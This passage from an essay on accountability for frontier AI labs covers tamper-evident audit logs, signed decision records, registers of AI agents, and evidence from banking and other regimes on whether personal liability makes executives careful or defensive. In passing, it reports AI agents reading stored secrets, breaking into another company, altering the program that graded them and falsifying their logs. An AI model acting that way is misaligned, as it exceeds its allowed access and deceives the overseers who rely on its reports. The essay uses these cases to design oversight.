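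Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian (2026) built free software that does this, described in *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models*. The software stores approvals, waivers of normal controls and formal statements of compliance in the same chain as training and deployment events. Each human decision has an owner, a reason, a scope and any conditions. They write that auditors can check the chain to confirm that nobody has altered or shortened the log, but this is too strong if the company holds the only copy. Someone with full access could change an old entry and recalculate every later fingerprint. To detect this, an outsider needs to hold a recent fingerprint for comparison, which the paper suggests as a way to strengthen the software.

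An intact hash chain can't reveal that an entry was never written. Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) demonstrated this in *Hearsay* with software that runs AI agents and records what they do. They made one such program leave out an AI model's reply in 14 runs and invent a sentence in another 14, and its hash chain passed every check in all 28. In a separate set of tests, comparing the software's log with a second log kept outside it caught 64 of 66 alterations and raised no false alarms on 84 unaltered records.

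Those figures come from coding agents, so they don't predict how often a lab would catch an executive, but the method carries over. A lab's deployment system can independently log every release and every change in who may use a model. An auditor can compare that log with the decision records to find any launch or record that has no match. The auditor can also check records of closed incidents against alert software, and records of skipped evaluations against a test calendar. These checks will still miss decisions that leave no trace in any other system, such as two managers agreeing in a chat not to plan an awkward test.

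An outsider should also hold a full, encrypted copy, because a fingerprint can expose a change but can't restore a deleted page. The auditors that labs have agreed to hire by 31 December could hold it, although the labs will pay them. The lab could publish the fingerprints without the contents, so that anyone who later obtained a page, in court for example, could check that it was the original.

A sensible retention period would be as long as the model or anything built from it remains in use, plus ten years, which combines the weapons standard's rule with the European code's. The test results, the filter and the model version need to last as long as the page that links to them, because a link to a deleted dashboard leaves the page unsupported. Labs should also keep records of models they decided not to release, since these show what the same executives considered too dangerous at the time.

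### Can one officer know enough?

No chief executive can personally verify a cyber test, a biological test and a network's security, so Lindqvist signs only that she considered the listed evidence and objections. Mwale signs that the test result is accurate. This works well in the invented release, where one missed limit dominated the decision, but less well when a model narrowly passes twelve tests and the danger lies in the combined results. Nobody who supplies evidence is responsible for assessing those results together, so somebody else, probably the head of safety, would have to sign a judgement about the whole model.

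Careful reading won't protect an officer from bad evidence either. Dai and colleagues showed people records of agents' work, some of which the researchers had secretly altered. Three people read each record, and by majority vote they flagged only 37 per cent of the altered ones and 10 per cent of the unaltered ones. The best AI reader did only a little better unless it also raised many more false alarms. The automatic comparison of logs therefore has to run before a page reaches the officer.

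The number of records also matters, because a chief executive might read ten a week properly, but not two hundred. If too many decisions count as high risk, senior executives will sign records that none of them has read.

### Would the name become a scapegoat?

Rosenbacke and colleagues want a serious accident to trigger a public review of both the institution and the decision-maker. Reviewers would ask whether the decision-maker disclosed the evidence, stated the uncertainty, answered the warning in writing and avoided retaliating against the critic. A reasonable decision should pass this review even if it ended badly.

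The on-call decision of 27 June is a hard case for this reply. A record that named only the engineer would have made them look responsible for the Hugging Face breach. A better record would also have listed the earlier incidents the engineer knew about, who approved running the test without monitors, and who set its schedule. Reviewers could then have seen whether the engineer had received the warning from May and who had made the test so dangerous to leave running.

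That would be fairer, but a board that wants to dismiss someone can ignore it, and so can a newspaper. People also find it hard to judge a decision as if they didn't know that a patient had died. A record can at most give someone like the engineer evidence for their defence.

### Would staff just fill in the form?

Software can check that a field in a decision record is filled in, but not that the words in it are meaningful. Brandes made 164 copies of three invented records, each with one defect. A basic format check caught all 51 copies with a missing section and none of the other 113. It also accepted a record in which the claim, the rule, the scope, the limits and the route for challenging the decision were all blank. Stricter checks caught the blanks, but no check can distinguish a specific reason from a stock phrase or detect a lie that is correctly formatted.

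Brandes also examined 25 explanations that online platforms had filed under EU law after restricting users' content. In 18 of them, no text explained why the item broke the rule. The sample is small, and a language model did the coding, which Brandes then checked.

Staff may also resist or evade record-keeping. *Accountability Capture* (Chappidi, Cobbe and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 100 people who build, manage or use algorithmic systems, and 23 reported that employees had done so. One described colleagues changing data in bulk to meet their targets before an audit, then changing it back afterwards. A hash chain with an outside fingerprint would expose these changes. Still, of the 58 respondents who said record-keeping had changed their organisation, 50 thought the changes were positive.

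One defence is for an outside reader to pick a few records at random and try to use each one to explain the decision, see what it covered, reach the same result from the evidence (or see why that is impossible), and find grounds for a challenge. Brandes derives the ten questions from these four uses. The reader should also interview some of the people named in the records, because a convincing record can be false.

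Rosenbacke and colleagues would add a published count of decisions that changed after a challenge. They prefer this to counting stops, because frequent stops could mean either alert supervision or poor work earlier on. A lab could inflate this count by inviting trivial objections and accepting them, and Rosenbacke and colleagues expect companies to game any such figure as soon as it matters. An AI model can also fill every box with a fluent reason in seconds. An officer should personally write the reason for an override, but nobody could reliably enforce that. The scheme seems most likely to fail by slowly becoming a formality, and random readings would delay that more effectively than better forms.

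### Could the record help attackers?

A hacker who read Lindqvist's page would learn that the filter had failed its test, and would learn how from the attached results. The obvious remedy is to keep the attack instructions in a separate, more secure file and put only that file's fingerprint on the page. Most investigators need the count and the reasons, and can request the instructions if they matter.

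A public summary carries some risk even without technical details. If a lab announced on launch day that its chief executive had overridden a cyber warning, hackers would start looking for the weakness that day. The lab could delay the summary until it had fixed the filter, but it should set a final publication date when it signs the record. Otherwise, it might keep postponing the summary because the fix was unfinished. Rosenbacke and colleagues point out that outsiders could use a public map of who holds which powers to decide whom to pressure. That risk is harder to avoid, because the map needs names to serve its purpose.

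The storage also has to be secure against the lab's own models. Axios reports that OpenAI's agents read 956 stored secrets inside the company during the July incident, including credentials for its security monitoring tool. A lab should keep its decision records on a system that no model under test can reach, and the outside copy would help if an agent damaged the original. With these precautions, a lab should address security concerns by restricting who reads its records rather than by leaving decisions unrecorded.

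### Who owns what an AI agent does?

Anthropic estimated that Claude led 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, under human supervision. Many steps between an executive's decision and its effects may therefore involve no human choice. Rosenbacke and colleagues propose a register in which each AI agent has a named owner, a one-line purpose written by that owner, only the permissions that purpose requires, and an expiry date. They compare this to a power of attorney, which gives a named person limited, revocable control in writing. They also cite a survey, conducted for a vendor of control tools, in which 82 per cent of organisations had found agents that nobody approved, but they advise readers to treat it as rough.

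The register should show who approved an agent's access as well as who owns the agent, because naming an owner doesn't fully settle who is responsible for what the agent does. If an agent does what its instructions allow, whoever gave the instructions should answer for the result. But nobody at OpenAI told the agents to attack Hugging Face. In a case like that, the people to ask are those who decided what the agents could reach and which safeguards to leave off. Answering for those decisions doesn't mean they foresaw the break-in or are to blame for it.

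An approval also has to match what the agent did. Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, gives the example of a firm that claims a person approves every external email. Its agent emails a file to a press address after a user clicks "confirm" in a chat window. The agent's log shows the click, but the separate server that issues permissions has no approval for that recipient and file, so the firm's claim is false. At a lab, permission to "deploy the update" should include the fingerprints of the exact model and filter. Otherwise an agent could replace the filter after the chief executive had signed and still appear to have permission.

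Zhao doesn't want people to confirm every action separately, because they may start approving automatically. A person can approve a defined batch in advance, and an auditor can still check each action against that batch. Neither method shows whether the person understood what they approved.

Agents shouldn't write the only account of their own work. Rosenbacke and colleagues report that during the July incident, agents altered the program that graded them and falsified their activity logs. Gaps can also appear without any deception. Dai and colleagues found that in 19 of 28 runs, SWE-agent, a widely used program for running coding agents, rejected some of the model's requests and saved neither the requests nor the rejections. None of the sixteen agent programs they examined kept a record that an outsider could check without trusting the program. A lab would have to build a separate log at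 the points where agents call the model and act on other systems.

The register gets weaker as the number of agents grows. An owner with 300 agents may renew them all with one click, and an agent may create others that the owner never hears about. New agents could inherit the owner, limits and expiry date of the agent that created them. That would at least give an investigator a name, but the owner might know almost nothing about the new agents. Zhao leaves the question of who is responsible in such chains for future work.

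Speed is harder still to manage, because a named person can't stop an action that finishes before they have read the alert. Rosenbacke and colleagues treat letting an agent run faster than people can respond as an irreversible decision that two people must approve in advance. At a lab running thousands of agents, that could mean thousands of joint approvals, or a few so broad that neither person could predict what they had allowed.

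## Does personal exposure make executives more careful or only more defensive?

An executive named on a decision record could lose a job, reputation, money or, in rare cases, liberty if the decision goes wrong. Supporters of personal exposure expect it to make executives more careful to prevent harm, while critics expect it to make them defensive and more concerned with avoiding blame. The same act can serve both purposes. For example, another week of tests might reveal a flaw, or might only give the chief executive who ordered it something to show an inquiry.

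Bankers who work under personal accountability rules mostly say they have become more careful. Studies of measurable results in banking, company accounts and workplace safety are more mixed, and none of the evidence comes from an AI lab.

### When would a penalty deter?

Tsetis complains that a fine on an AI company is often a small fraction of its turnover, while its leaders stand to make billions from the risks they take. Tsetis would punish individuals only when they knowingly ship a seriously dangerous system, underfund or ignore their safety teams, or hide problems from regulators and the public.

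That threat can prevent harm only if the person facing it controls the risk. In the invented release, punishing Joan Mwale, the evaluation lead, would achieve nothing because she couldn't stop the launch. Hanna Lindqvist, the chief executive, could have stopped it, but she couldn't control which model the criminals would choose.

The penalty also has to be likely enough to matter. Criminologists generally find that the chance of punishment deters people more than its severity, so even a harsh penalty may deter little if it applies only after a rare disaster. Suppose that launching on time is worth $5 million to Lindqvist in shares, that the launch has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing a disaster, and that after a disaster she would have a 1 in 5 chance of paying a $10 million fine. On average, she would pay $2,000 per launch. Suppose instead that a regulator fines executives $1 million for overriding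 a safety warning without a written reason, and catches half of them. If she overrode a warning to launch and gave no reason, she would pay $500,000 on average. The smaller fine deters far more because it doesn't depend on a disaster that will probably never happen. It is harder to put a dollar figure on prison and disgrace, and some executives would worry about the harm even without a penalty.

Finally, personal exposure makes executives more careful only if nobody else pays for them. Companies registered in Delaware can often cover the legal costs and damages of officers who acted in good faith, and can buy insurance for them. *Outside Director Liability* (Black, Cheffins and Klausner, 2006) found 13 cases in 25 years in which outside directors of American public companies had paid out of their own pockets. Executives are more exposed than outside directors, but the same insurance usually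 covers them. Lin, Officer and Zou (2011) found that Canadian companies with more of this insurance paid higher premiums for acquisitions, and that investors reacted worse to the deals. The insurance may have made executives careless, but companies planning risky deals may also buy more of it.

British financial regulators don't let a firm pay a manager's fine or insure against it. Insurance can still pay for the manager's lawyers.

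### What bankers report

The Prudential Regulation Authority surveyed banks and insurers for its *Evaluation of the Senior Managers and Certification Regime* (2020). In the survey, 94 per cent of senior managers and 96 per cent of firms said the regime had changed behaviour in the industry for the better. About 120 people answered each version of the question.

Reid, in *Evaluating the outcomes of SMCR*, objects that the sample covered less than 10 per cent of about 1,500 firms. This is a fairly minor problem, because a balanced sample of 120 can describe 1,500 firms reasonably well. A bigger problem is that the firms were answering their own regulator, which the PRA acknowledges is a reason for caution. The question also covered the whole industry, so a manager could answer yes without having changed anything.

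The Banking Standards Board, an independent body, asked bank employees whether their senior leaders took responsibility, especially when things went wrong. The share who agreed rose from 58 per cent in 2016 to 66 per cent in 2019. Employees are better placed to judge this than the leaders themselves, and an increase of 8 points is more believable than near-unanimous approval. But the board widened the group of employees it surveyed between 2016 and 2019, and it did not compare these banks with similar ones outside the regime.

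The PRA also looked at how firms had penalised individuals. Firms must notify the regulators when they discipline someone for breaking the conduct rules. In about four and a half years, the PRA received 16 such notices about senior managers, though firms had about 7,850 senior management posts. Senior managers may have behaved extremely well, or their firms may have been reluctant to discipline them. Firms also cut the bonuses of responsible individuals after nearly 400 serious risk events between 2014 and 2018, but the PRA couldn't show that the regime had any effect beyond that of older rules on pay.

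Risk-taking is harder still to assess. UK Finance, the banks' trade association, surveyed 60 senior managers at 25 banks and reported that banks had become more cautious, according to Mondaq's *Banks are now less likely to take risks and their senior figures*. The survey found less evidence of change among other staff. These findings are managers' impressions. A proper test would compare British banks' losses with those of similar banks elsewhere and allow for new capital rules, Brexit and the pandemic, which affected banks in the same years.

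Interviews are better for finding out how the regime changes people's work. For *Accountability in UK Financial Services*, Hickman and Brener (2024) interviewed senior people in the industry. Some described more conscientious decisions and clearer records of them. Others described managers who call in lawyers or avoid risk to protect themselves, which the researchers call a "cover your back" mentality. An earlier paper, *Reforming Bank Culture* (Hickman, 2023), concluded that the regime was sound in principle but falling short in practice.

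Research on Australia's regime for bank executives is more encouraging. Sheedy and Canestrari‐Soh (2023), in *Does executive accountability enhance risk management and risk culture?*, combined a survey with 41 interviews at 15 organisations. They found that the regime made senior executives feel more accountable, and that this was associated with slower, more diligent thinking. Slides by Sheedy describe the interviewees as executives in risk, compliance and assurance. They would know whether their colleagues took risk more seriously, but their departments also gain influence when colleagues do so. In early results from the project, Sheedy found no link between feeling accountable and excessive stress at work. Stress was higher where executives saw a gap between what their bank said about risk and what it did.

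### How often do British regulators punish senior managers?

Very few senior managers have been penalised under the regime. In response to a freedom-of-information request, the FCA, the regime's other regulator, said that 15 of the 18 investigations into senior managers that ended between 2016 and 2020 closed without formal enforcement. The other three produced a fine, a ban and a written promise about future conduct. Years later, the PRA fined the former chief executive of Wyelands Bank £118,808, partly for not taking reasonable steps to control the business. According to JD Supra's *Former chief executive of bank fined*, this was only the third successful action against a senior manager for breaking the regime's conduct rules since 2016.

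The regulators have become more active. According to Ashurst, the FCA opened investigations into 45 individuals between November 2024 and July 2025, including seven senior managers, three of whom were chief executives. The FCA's *Enforcement data* for the year to March 2026 show fines on 18 individuals totalling about £7 million, but don't separate senior managers from everyone else. The industry was still waiting in March for a case to clarify what the regime's duty of responsibility requires, according to Latham & Watkins' *Impactful Deterrence and Doing the Right Thing* (2026).

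Several of the larger recent cases concerned honesty with the regulator. Stephenson Harwood's *FCA Decision Notice in the case of Carlos Ricardo Fuenmayor* describes a senior manager who kept quiet about frozen accounts, and places the case in a trend that includes Jes Staley, the former chief executive of Barclays. In July 2025, the FCA banned a Mr Alba and fined him £1,049,500 for giving it false and misleading information, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *Senior Managers*. Misleading a regulator is easier to prove than taking an unreasonable risk. A manager who studied these cases would learn more about being candid with the FCA than about how much testing is enough.

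Hickman and Brener's interviewees disagreed about whether so few cases meant the regime had failed. It might be preventing trouble before it becomes a case, or managers might have worked out that they have little to fear. The regime also puts pressure on managers without fines. When PRA supervisors find a problem at a bank, they ask which senior manager is responsible for fixing it. About 70 per cent of supervisors told the PRA in 2019 that the regime had helped them hold individuals to account. The PRA's power over appointments adds to the pressure. In the year to September 2020 it received 1,360 applications, and firms withdrew 98. It had never formally rejected one, perhaps because a firm can withdraw a weak candidate first.

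A frontier AI lab has no supervisor who asks such questions every month and can bar an executive from a job. A lab that copied the statements of responsibilities without the supervision might therefore benefit much less than the surveys of bankers suggest.

### What changed when researchers measured it

*Sarbanes-Oxley and Corporate Risk-Taking* (Bargeron, Lehn and Zutter, 2010) compared American public companies with British and Canadian ones before and after the 2002 act that made American executives certify their companies' accounts. After the act, the American companies reduced investment in research and equipment relative to the others, held more cash, and had less volatile share prices.

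This is good evidence that companies took less risk, but weaker evidence that personal exposure was the reason, because the same act also required more independent directors and expensive checks on internal controls, and it came soon after the dotcom crash. Taking less risk also doesn't necessarily mean causing less harm. A drug company that abandons a promising trial and a power company that abandons a dangerous shortcut would both look more cautious in these figures.

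*Real and Accrual-Based Earnings Management in the Pre- and Post-Sarbanes-Oxley Periods* (Cohen, Dey and Lys, 2008) found that after the act, companies did less to flatter their profits with accounting estimates and more with business decisions, such as cutting research or offering discounts to bring sales forward. An executive could truthfully certify the resulting accounts. Similarly, if a lab requires a signature for public releases but not for internal use, its executives might avoid signing for a doubtful model by keeping it in-house, where it can still do damage.

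The cleanest evidence on bank risk comes from the 19th century, when New England states changed their marriage laws so that creditors could no longer take a wife's property to pay her husband's debts. The change applied only to new marriages, so two bankers in the same town could have very different amounts to lose depending on when they married. *For Richer, for Poorer* (Koudijs, Salisbury and Sran, 2021) found that banks run by the better-protected men borrowed more, were more likely to break lending rules, and lost more capital in the depression of the 1870s. The effect was strongest for men with rich wives. The study found no sign that protecting bankers increased local investment, so the caution of the exposed bankers doesn't seem to have done their towns much harm.

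The study's use of wedding dates comes close to a random experiment, which makes it more convincing than a survey. But modern executives are seldom exposed as automatically as these bankers, who stood to lose family money directly if their bank failed, without a prosecutor having to be persuaded to act and without an insurer to cover the loss.

South Korea has tried something much harsher. Under its Serious Accidents Punishment Act, the head of a business faces at least a year in prison, or a fine of up to 1 billion won (about $700,000), if a worker dies because the head neglected certain safety duties. The act applied from January 2022 to workplaces with at least 50 employees and to large construction projects, and from January 2024 to most smaller ones. The labour ministry's count of deaths in the accidents it investigates allows a rough comparison:

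| Year | Deaths at larger workplaces, covered from 2022 | Deaths at smaller workplaces, mostly covered from 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 248 | 435 |
| 2022 | 256 | 388 |
| 2023 | 244 | 354 |
| 2024 | 250 | 339 |

Between 2021 and 2023, deaths fell by 19 per cent where the act didn't yet apply and by less than 2 per cent where it did. Total deaths then rose from 443 in the first nine months of 2024 to 457 in the same months of 2025.

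These figures do not show that threatening executives has no effect. Parliament passed the act a year before it took effect, so large companies may have started to improve in 2021. A slump in construction probably reduced deaths at small sites, and the figures are not adjusted for hours worked. A single accident can also distort a year's total, as when a fire at a battery factory killed 23 people in June 2024. Still, deaths at large companies did not fall quickly once executives faced the threat of prison.

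Weak enforcement may be part of the explanation. The act threatened severe punishment, but South Korea's National Assembly Research Service reported in 2025 that most cases under it were still being investigated and that courts had suspended about 86 per cent of the prison sentences they imposed.

### What defensive executives do

*C. Y. A.* (Artinger, Artinger and Gigerenzer, 2019) surveyed 950 managers in a public administration about their ten most important decisions of the past year. About 80 per cent had made at least one defensive decision, choosing an option that was easier to justify over one they thought better, and on average a quarter of the ten decisions were defensive. The managers were judging their own motives from memory, and most of them faced criticism or a stalled career rather than prosecution. Lab executives already face those pressures, which makes the result more worrying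 for labs in one respect, because a decision record would add to a defensive habit that probably already exists.

Researchers have measured the harm from defensive behavior in medicine. In *Is More Information Better?*, Dranove, Kessler, McClellan and Satterthwaite (2003) found that after New York and Pennsylvania began publishing death rates for heart surgery, surgeons and hospitals selected healthier patients, and sicker patients did worse. A lab executive judged by the number of incidents could similarly refuse to serve hospitals, where a failure would make headlines, and serve advertisers instead.

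Good candidates may also refuse senior posts. AIMA, a trade body for hedge funds and other investment managers, predicts in *Held to account* that some future leaders will do so because of the personal accountability. However, most firms under the British regime told the PRA that they could still recruit the people they needed, and Hickman and Brener were surprised by how little effect they found. Their interviewees didn't support reports that candidates were demanding "danger money", though some had seen people put off, particularly from posts as non-executive directors. Firms also told the PRA that it was hard to recruit from technology companies, partly because those skills were in demand everywhere. AI executives are more like these technology recruits than career bankers, since they are rich, other labs want them, and they aren't used to regulators.

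People who do accept a post may delay too much. A delay is excessive if the extra work could not change the decision. In the invented release, 40 attacks left a plausible range of 2 to 20 per cent for the true success rate, against a limit of 2.5 per cent, and the safety committee wanted 400 more. If 30 of those had succeeded, the plausible range would have narrowed to roughly 5 to 10 per cent, showing that the model was over the limit. Another 4,000 attacks might have narrowed it to between 7 and 8 per cent, but the model would still have been over the limit. An executive who asked for the 400 attacks would have been careful, but then asking for another 4,000 would probably have been defensive.

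Setting a deadline is not a reliable way to fix delay. *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems* (Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn, 2008) found that medicines the American regulator approved just before its deadlines were more likely to have serious safety problems later.

The last defensive tactic is to move formal responsibility to someone else. After South Korea passed its law, many large companies appointed chief safety officers, and critics suspected they wanted someone other than the chief executive to face prosecution. In laboratory games, people who delegated an unfair choice shifted most of the punishment to the delegate. Staff can also pass responsibility up to their superiors. Six months after the British regime began, Pinsent Masons' *Six months on, Senior Managers Regime has increased interest in individual accountability* reported that bank staff were escalating many concerns defensively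 and that many senior managers were seeking their own lawyers. Too much escalation wastes executives' time, but it is safer than too little. If the engineers who saw unauthorised traffic at OpenAI in May 2026 had escalated defensively, someone senior might have connected it to the alert in June.

A lab can limit the downward movement of responsibility by protecting people who stop work. Rosenbacke and colleagues cite Toyota's andon cord, which any worker can pull to halt the production line without being punished. A junior engineer at a lab should likewise be able to pause a test without punishment, but only a senior officer should be able to accept the risk of continuing, so that nobody gains by giving the engineer a grander title.

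### Security chiefs after Uber and SolarWinds

Chief information security officers are the closest equivalent to a lab's head of safety. They understand a technical danger better than their bosses, depend on others for money and authority, and can expect blame if an attacker succeeds.

In 2016, hackers stole data on 57 million Uber customers and drivers. Joe Sullivan, the company's security chief, arranged to pay them $100,000 through its bug bounty program, which was meant for people who report security flaws, and had them sign nondisclosure agreements. The Federal Trade Commission was already investigating an earlier breach at Uber, and Sullivan didn't tell it about this one. In 2022, a jury convicted him of obstructing the commission and concealing a crime. He received three years' probation and a $50,000 fine. At sentencing, the judge asked why prosecutors hadn't charged Travis Kalanick,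 the chief executive at the time, who had known about the payment.

The Securities and Exchange Commission sued SolarWinds and its security chief, Timothy Brown, in October 2023, alleging that they had misled investors about the company's security. A judge dismissed most of the claims in July 2024. The commission dropped the rest in November 2025, so Brown paid no penalty, though he had been a defendant for two years.

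As in the recent British cases, the accusation against each man was that someone had hidden or misdescribed a problem, not merely that hackers had got in. Yet many of their peers took the cases as a warning about the job itself. In a 2024 survey for BlackFog, which sells security products, 70 per cent of security leaders said that stories of personal liability had worsened their opinion of the role. Only 10 per cent said that the trend had brought in more money for security. BlackFog had a reason to publicise its customers' anxiety, but the results suggest that the threat of liability can frighten people who don't control the budget without giving them the means to reduce the risk.

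A lab that made its head of safety the only named officer would invite the same result. At OpenAI or Anthropic, that person might warn about everything to be on record, making important warnings harder to pick out. It would be fairer and more useful to hold the head of safety personally accountable for hiding or distorting evidence, and the chief executive for deciding to go ahead despite the evidence.

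### Judging the decision or the result

Whether exposure makes people careful or defensive also depends on what reviewers judge. Psychologists distinguish outcome accountability, where people answer for the results of their decisions, from process accountability, where they answer for how they decided.

*Accounting for the Effects of Accountability* (Lerner and Tetlock, 1999) reviewed decades of experiments and found that most kinds of accountability don't improve thinking. People thought harder and more self-critically only when they learned, before forming an opinion, that they would need to explain themselves to an audience whose views they didn't know. The audience also had to be well informed, interested in accuracy, entitled to ask for their reasons, and more concerned with the process than the result. When people knew what the audience wanted to hear, they tended to agree with it,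 and when they had already committed themselves, they looked for justifications.

Those conditions suggest naming Lindqvist as the decision-maker when testing starts. If she learns of her role the day before the launch, with customers already waiting, she will probably fill the record with justifications. The conditions also suggest a problem with boards as an audience, because a chief executive may already know that her directors want to beat a rival.

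Judging people on how they decide can also make it easier for them to abandon a mistake. Simonson and Staw (1992), in *Deescalation Strategies*, had students spend marketing money on a product, told them it was doing badly, and offered them more money to spend. Those who expected to answer for how they decided put less into the failing product. Students spending imaginary budgets are very different from executives, but executives face a similar temptation to keep backing a model after two years of work.

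If an executive is penalized for every bad outcome, and some releases will go wrong however well she tests, her only sure protection is to release nothing, resign, or let someone else sign. Under a process standard, she is penalized only for ignoring evidence or leaving a warning unanswered, so she can protect herself by doing the work. The British regime takes this approach, judging managers on whether they took reasonable steps.

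Later research complicates the advice. In *Accountability and Adaptive Performance under Uncertainty*, Chang, Atanasov and colleagues (2017) randomly assigned more than a thousand forecasters in a ten-month tournament to answer for their accuracy, their methods, or both. Those who answered for accuracy made better forecasts than those who answered for methods, and the gap grew over time, but the methods group shared more useful knowledge with others. Answering for both gave some of each benefit.

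The forecasters could learn from results because they kept finding out whether they were right. A chief executive who accepts a 1 in 1,000 risk of catastrophe will almost certainly see nothing happen, and won't learn whether the estimate was right. But the record of a decision also contains smaller predictions that can be checked within weeks, such as how many attacks will get past a filter in its first month. A lab could score executives on those predictions and judge the decision to release by how they made it.

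A process standard encourages box-ticking. Patil, Tetlock and Mellers (2017), in *Accountability Systems and Group Norms*, found that people who answered for their process tended to follow recommended practice even when departing from it would have been wiser. *The senior managers and certification regime in financial firms* warns that rigid enforcement and firms' reliance on tick-box measures of culture could together lead people to equate a sound culture with mere compliance. Applying such a process to everyone is also expensive. In October 2026, British regulators proposed to stop requiring firms to certify about 139,000 less senior people, according to EconoTimes' *UK Regulators Propose Ending Certification for About 139,000 People* (2026). The FCA estimated that the proposals could save firms £229.9 million a year, which is about £1,650 for each of those people.

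The danger of merely defensive behavior is greatest where nobody knows what good practice looks like, which is true of much AI safety testing. An executive can commission a long report from a respected consultant, copy a rival's checklist, and satisfy a reviewer who has no better standard to apply. Rosenbacke and colleagues propose writing the standard before the work begins, much as medical researchers register in advance what will count as success in a trial. This stops a lab from changing the standard later, but the standard itself may still be poor.

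Reviewers may struggle to judge how a decision was made separately from how it turned out. In *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation*, Baron and Hershey (1988) described medical and other decisions to volunteers, who rated the same decision as worse when it had turned out badly. A lab could partly correct for this by having outsiders review a sample of decisions before anyone knows the results, so that executives see what reviewers accept in ordinary circumstances.

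### Is more caution a cost or the aim?

When a release could cause severe harm, supporters of personal exposure may want some of the caution that critics call a chilling effect. A lab gets the revenue from launching early, but strangers bear most of the damage if a model helps to spread a disease or shut down hospitals. No court can make the company pay more than it owns, so a large enough disaster would leave victims uncompensated. Deaths are also irreversible, unlike a week's delay. If a disaster would do $1 billion of damage, a week of tests that lowered its probability by one percentage point would prevent $10 million in expected damage. On this view, executives without personal exposure take too much risk, and fear moves them closer to the right level of caution.

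The best reply is that personal exposure doesn't make executives most afraid of the worst harms. If a $20 million judgment would bankrupt an executive, a $20 billion disaster puts no more of their money at risk. Smaller failures are also far more likely, so a frightened executive may spend most of their effort preventing embarrassing chatbot answers and privacy complaints, and little more than before preventing a catastrophe. Caution can also cause harm. A model that finds software flaws can help a hospital fix its systems before criminals attack them, and patients harmed by a delay in releasing it will never know whom to blame. If only one lab slows down, its customers can move to a rival with weaker safeguards.

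Each argument is right about a different kind of decision. Lindqvist's override involved severe harm and a failed limit, so a strong personal reason to hesitate would have been useful, even if it sometimes delayed a safe model. The same pressure on a routine update that passed every test would mostly waste time. Personal exposure should therefore be greatest for overrides and for risks of irreversible harm. A lab could also require an executive to sign off on a long delay, giving a reason and a date to reconsider it, so that delaying isn't automatically safer for the executive's career.

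Labs have also found options between launching and waiting. The limited releases of GPT-6 Astra and Mythos Preview addressed the danger and still let some people use the models. As far as outsiders can tell, no executive at either company would have faced a personal legal penalty for choosing otherwise, so personal exposure isn't the only thing that can make a lab careful. It might matter more at a company whose leaders are less worried to begin with.

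## Would labs stop writing things down?

Executives who ignore a safety warning have more reason to keep the decision off paper than those who take it seriously. If labs recorded decisions only when it suited the people making them, investigators would find many records of sensible decisions and very few of reckless ones.

### Ways to leave no evidence

If Hanna Lindqvist, who signed the page in the invented release, had worried more about a future trial, she could have telephoned Peter Strand of the safety committee and left no trace except their memories. She could have argued with him in a chat that was automatically deleted the next day. She could have written "safety considerations reviewed, proceeding to launch", which would have been accurate but uninformative. Or she could have copied the lab's general counsel into an ordinary argument about launch dates and marked it "privileged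 and confidential".

That heading invokes legal privilege, the right to keep certain communications with lawyers out of court. In the United States, privilege covers confidential communications made to seek or give legal advice. It doesn't cover the underlying facts, and copying in a lawyer doesn't turn a business discussion into legal advice. A false label can still keep a message out of court, because the other side can't read the message to check, and a judge has time to examine only a few of the thousands that a large company may withhold.

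Some people have innocent reasons for letting chats expire or writing less down. Expired chats leave less for a hacker to steal, and lawyers tell clients to write less because a careless joke can look like a confession in court. But the lab also loses records it may need itself. If a chat about the June alert had been deleted, neither a prosecutor nor the OpenAI leaders who handled the July outage could have used it.

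### Google's deleted chats

The best-documented case is that of Google, which also runs a frontier lab. For years, its internal chat system deleted many messages after 24 hours unless an employee switched the history on. When Epic Games sued Google over its app store in 2020, Google had a duty to keep relevant evidence, but it let each employee decide which chats to save. After a hearing, Judge James Donato found that Google had wilfully failed to preserve relevant business messages.

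The trial made Google look worse. In a later order, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California (2024) described evidence that employees, including the chief executive, had improperly claimed privilege to keep messages secret. It also described a widespread understanding at the company that people should avoid preserving discussions of sensitive topics.

Ben Edelman's *Google Discovery Violations in Epic Games v. Google* quotes Google's defence that it had taken reasonable steps, that the rules didn't demand perfection, and that nobody had explained why important evidence would be in the chats and not in the many emails and documents it had handed over. Donato disagreed and chose an adverse inference as the remedy, which let jurors assume that the lost chats would have hurt Google. They found for Epic in December 2023.

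The federal government made a similar allegation in its case over Google's search business. The U.S. Department of Justice (2023) told the court that Google should have suspended automatic deletion of chats in mid-2019, when it could reasonably expect a lawsuit. Even if an employee turned chat history on halfway through a conversation, the earlier part disappeared. Judge Amit Mehta ruled against Google on the main issue in August 2024 but declined to penalise it for the deleted chats, because a penalty wouldn't have changed the result. He warned that a company that leaves its employees to preserve evidence does so at its own risk. Judge Leonie Brinkema took much the same approach in 2025, in a case about Google's advertising technology.

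Edelman's *Google Android Tying Confirmed Unlawful* reports that in May 2025 a separate group of plaintiffs in New York asked to seek an adverse inference, alleging that Google had a policy of mislabelling sensitive information as privileged. Unlike Donato's finding about the chats, this is still an allegation.

None of these cases concerned AI safety. Google lost all three decided cases at least in large part despite deleting chats, though nobody can know what those chats would have added. An executive deciding whether to write something down might also notice that two of the three judges imposed no penalty for the missing messages.

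### Meta's lawyers and the research on teenagers

Deleting evidence in a lawsuit is plainly wrong, but the limits on how lawyers may shape unfinished research are less clear. The District of Columbia sued Meta under its consumer protection law in 2023, in a case about the mental health of teenage users. In October 2025 Judge Yvonne Williams ordered Meta to hand over four documents in which its researchers discussed advice from its lawyers.

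The D.C. Superior Court's *Order Granting the District's Opposed Motion for an Order Finding No Privilege* summarises four Meta communications. In two, researchers passed on advice to remove passages showing that Meta knew teenagers were developmentally vulnerable, because government investigators could use them. The third described lawyers' efforts to block or redesign research on harm to teenagers' mental health. The fourth concerned a presentation about harmful content that researchers had planned to give to Meta's executives. The fourth matters most for tracing decisions, because executives can't respond to a warning that staff have removed from a presentation.

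Williams assumed that privilege covered the documents but applied the crime-fraud exception, which removes protection from communications that further a crime or fraud. She read earlier cases as extending the exception to comparable misconduct. She found probable cause to believe that Meta had sought and followed advice meant to obscure its liability, but wrote that she was not being asked to decide whether it had really done so. Meta didn't challenge the veracity of the messages. Its spokesperson called them routine and appropriate discussions with lawyers, according to Engadget's *Meta lawyers tried to block internal research showing teen harm, judge rules*.

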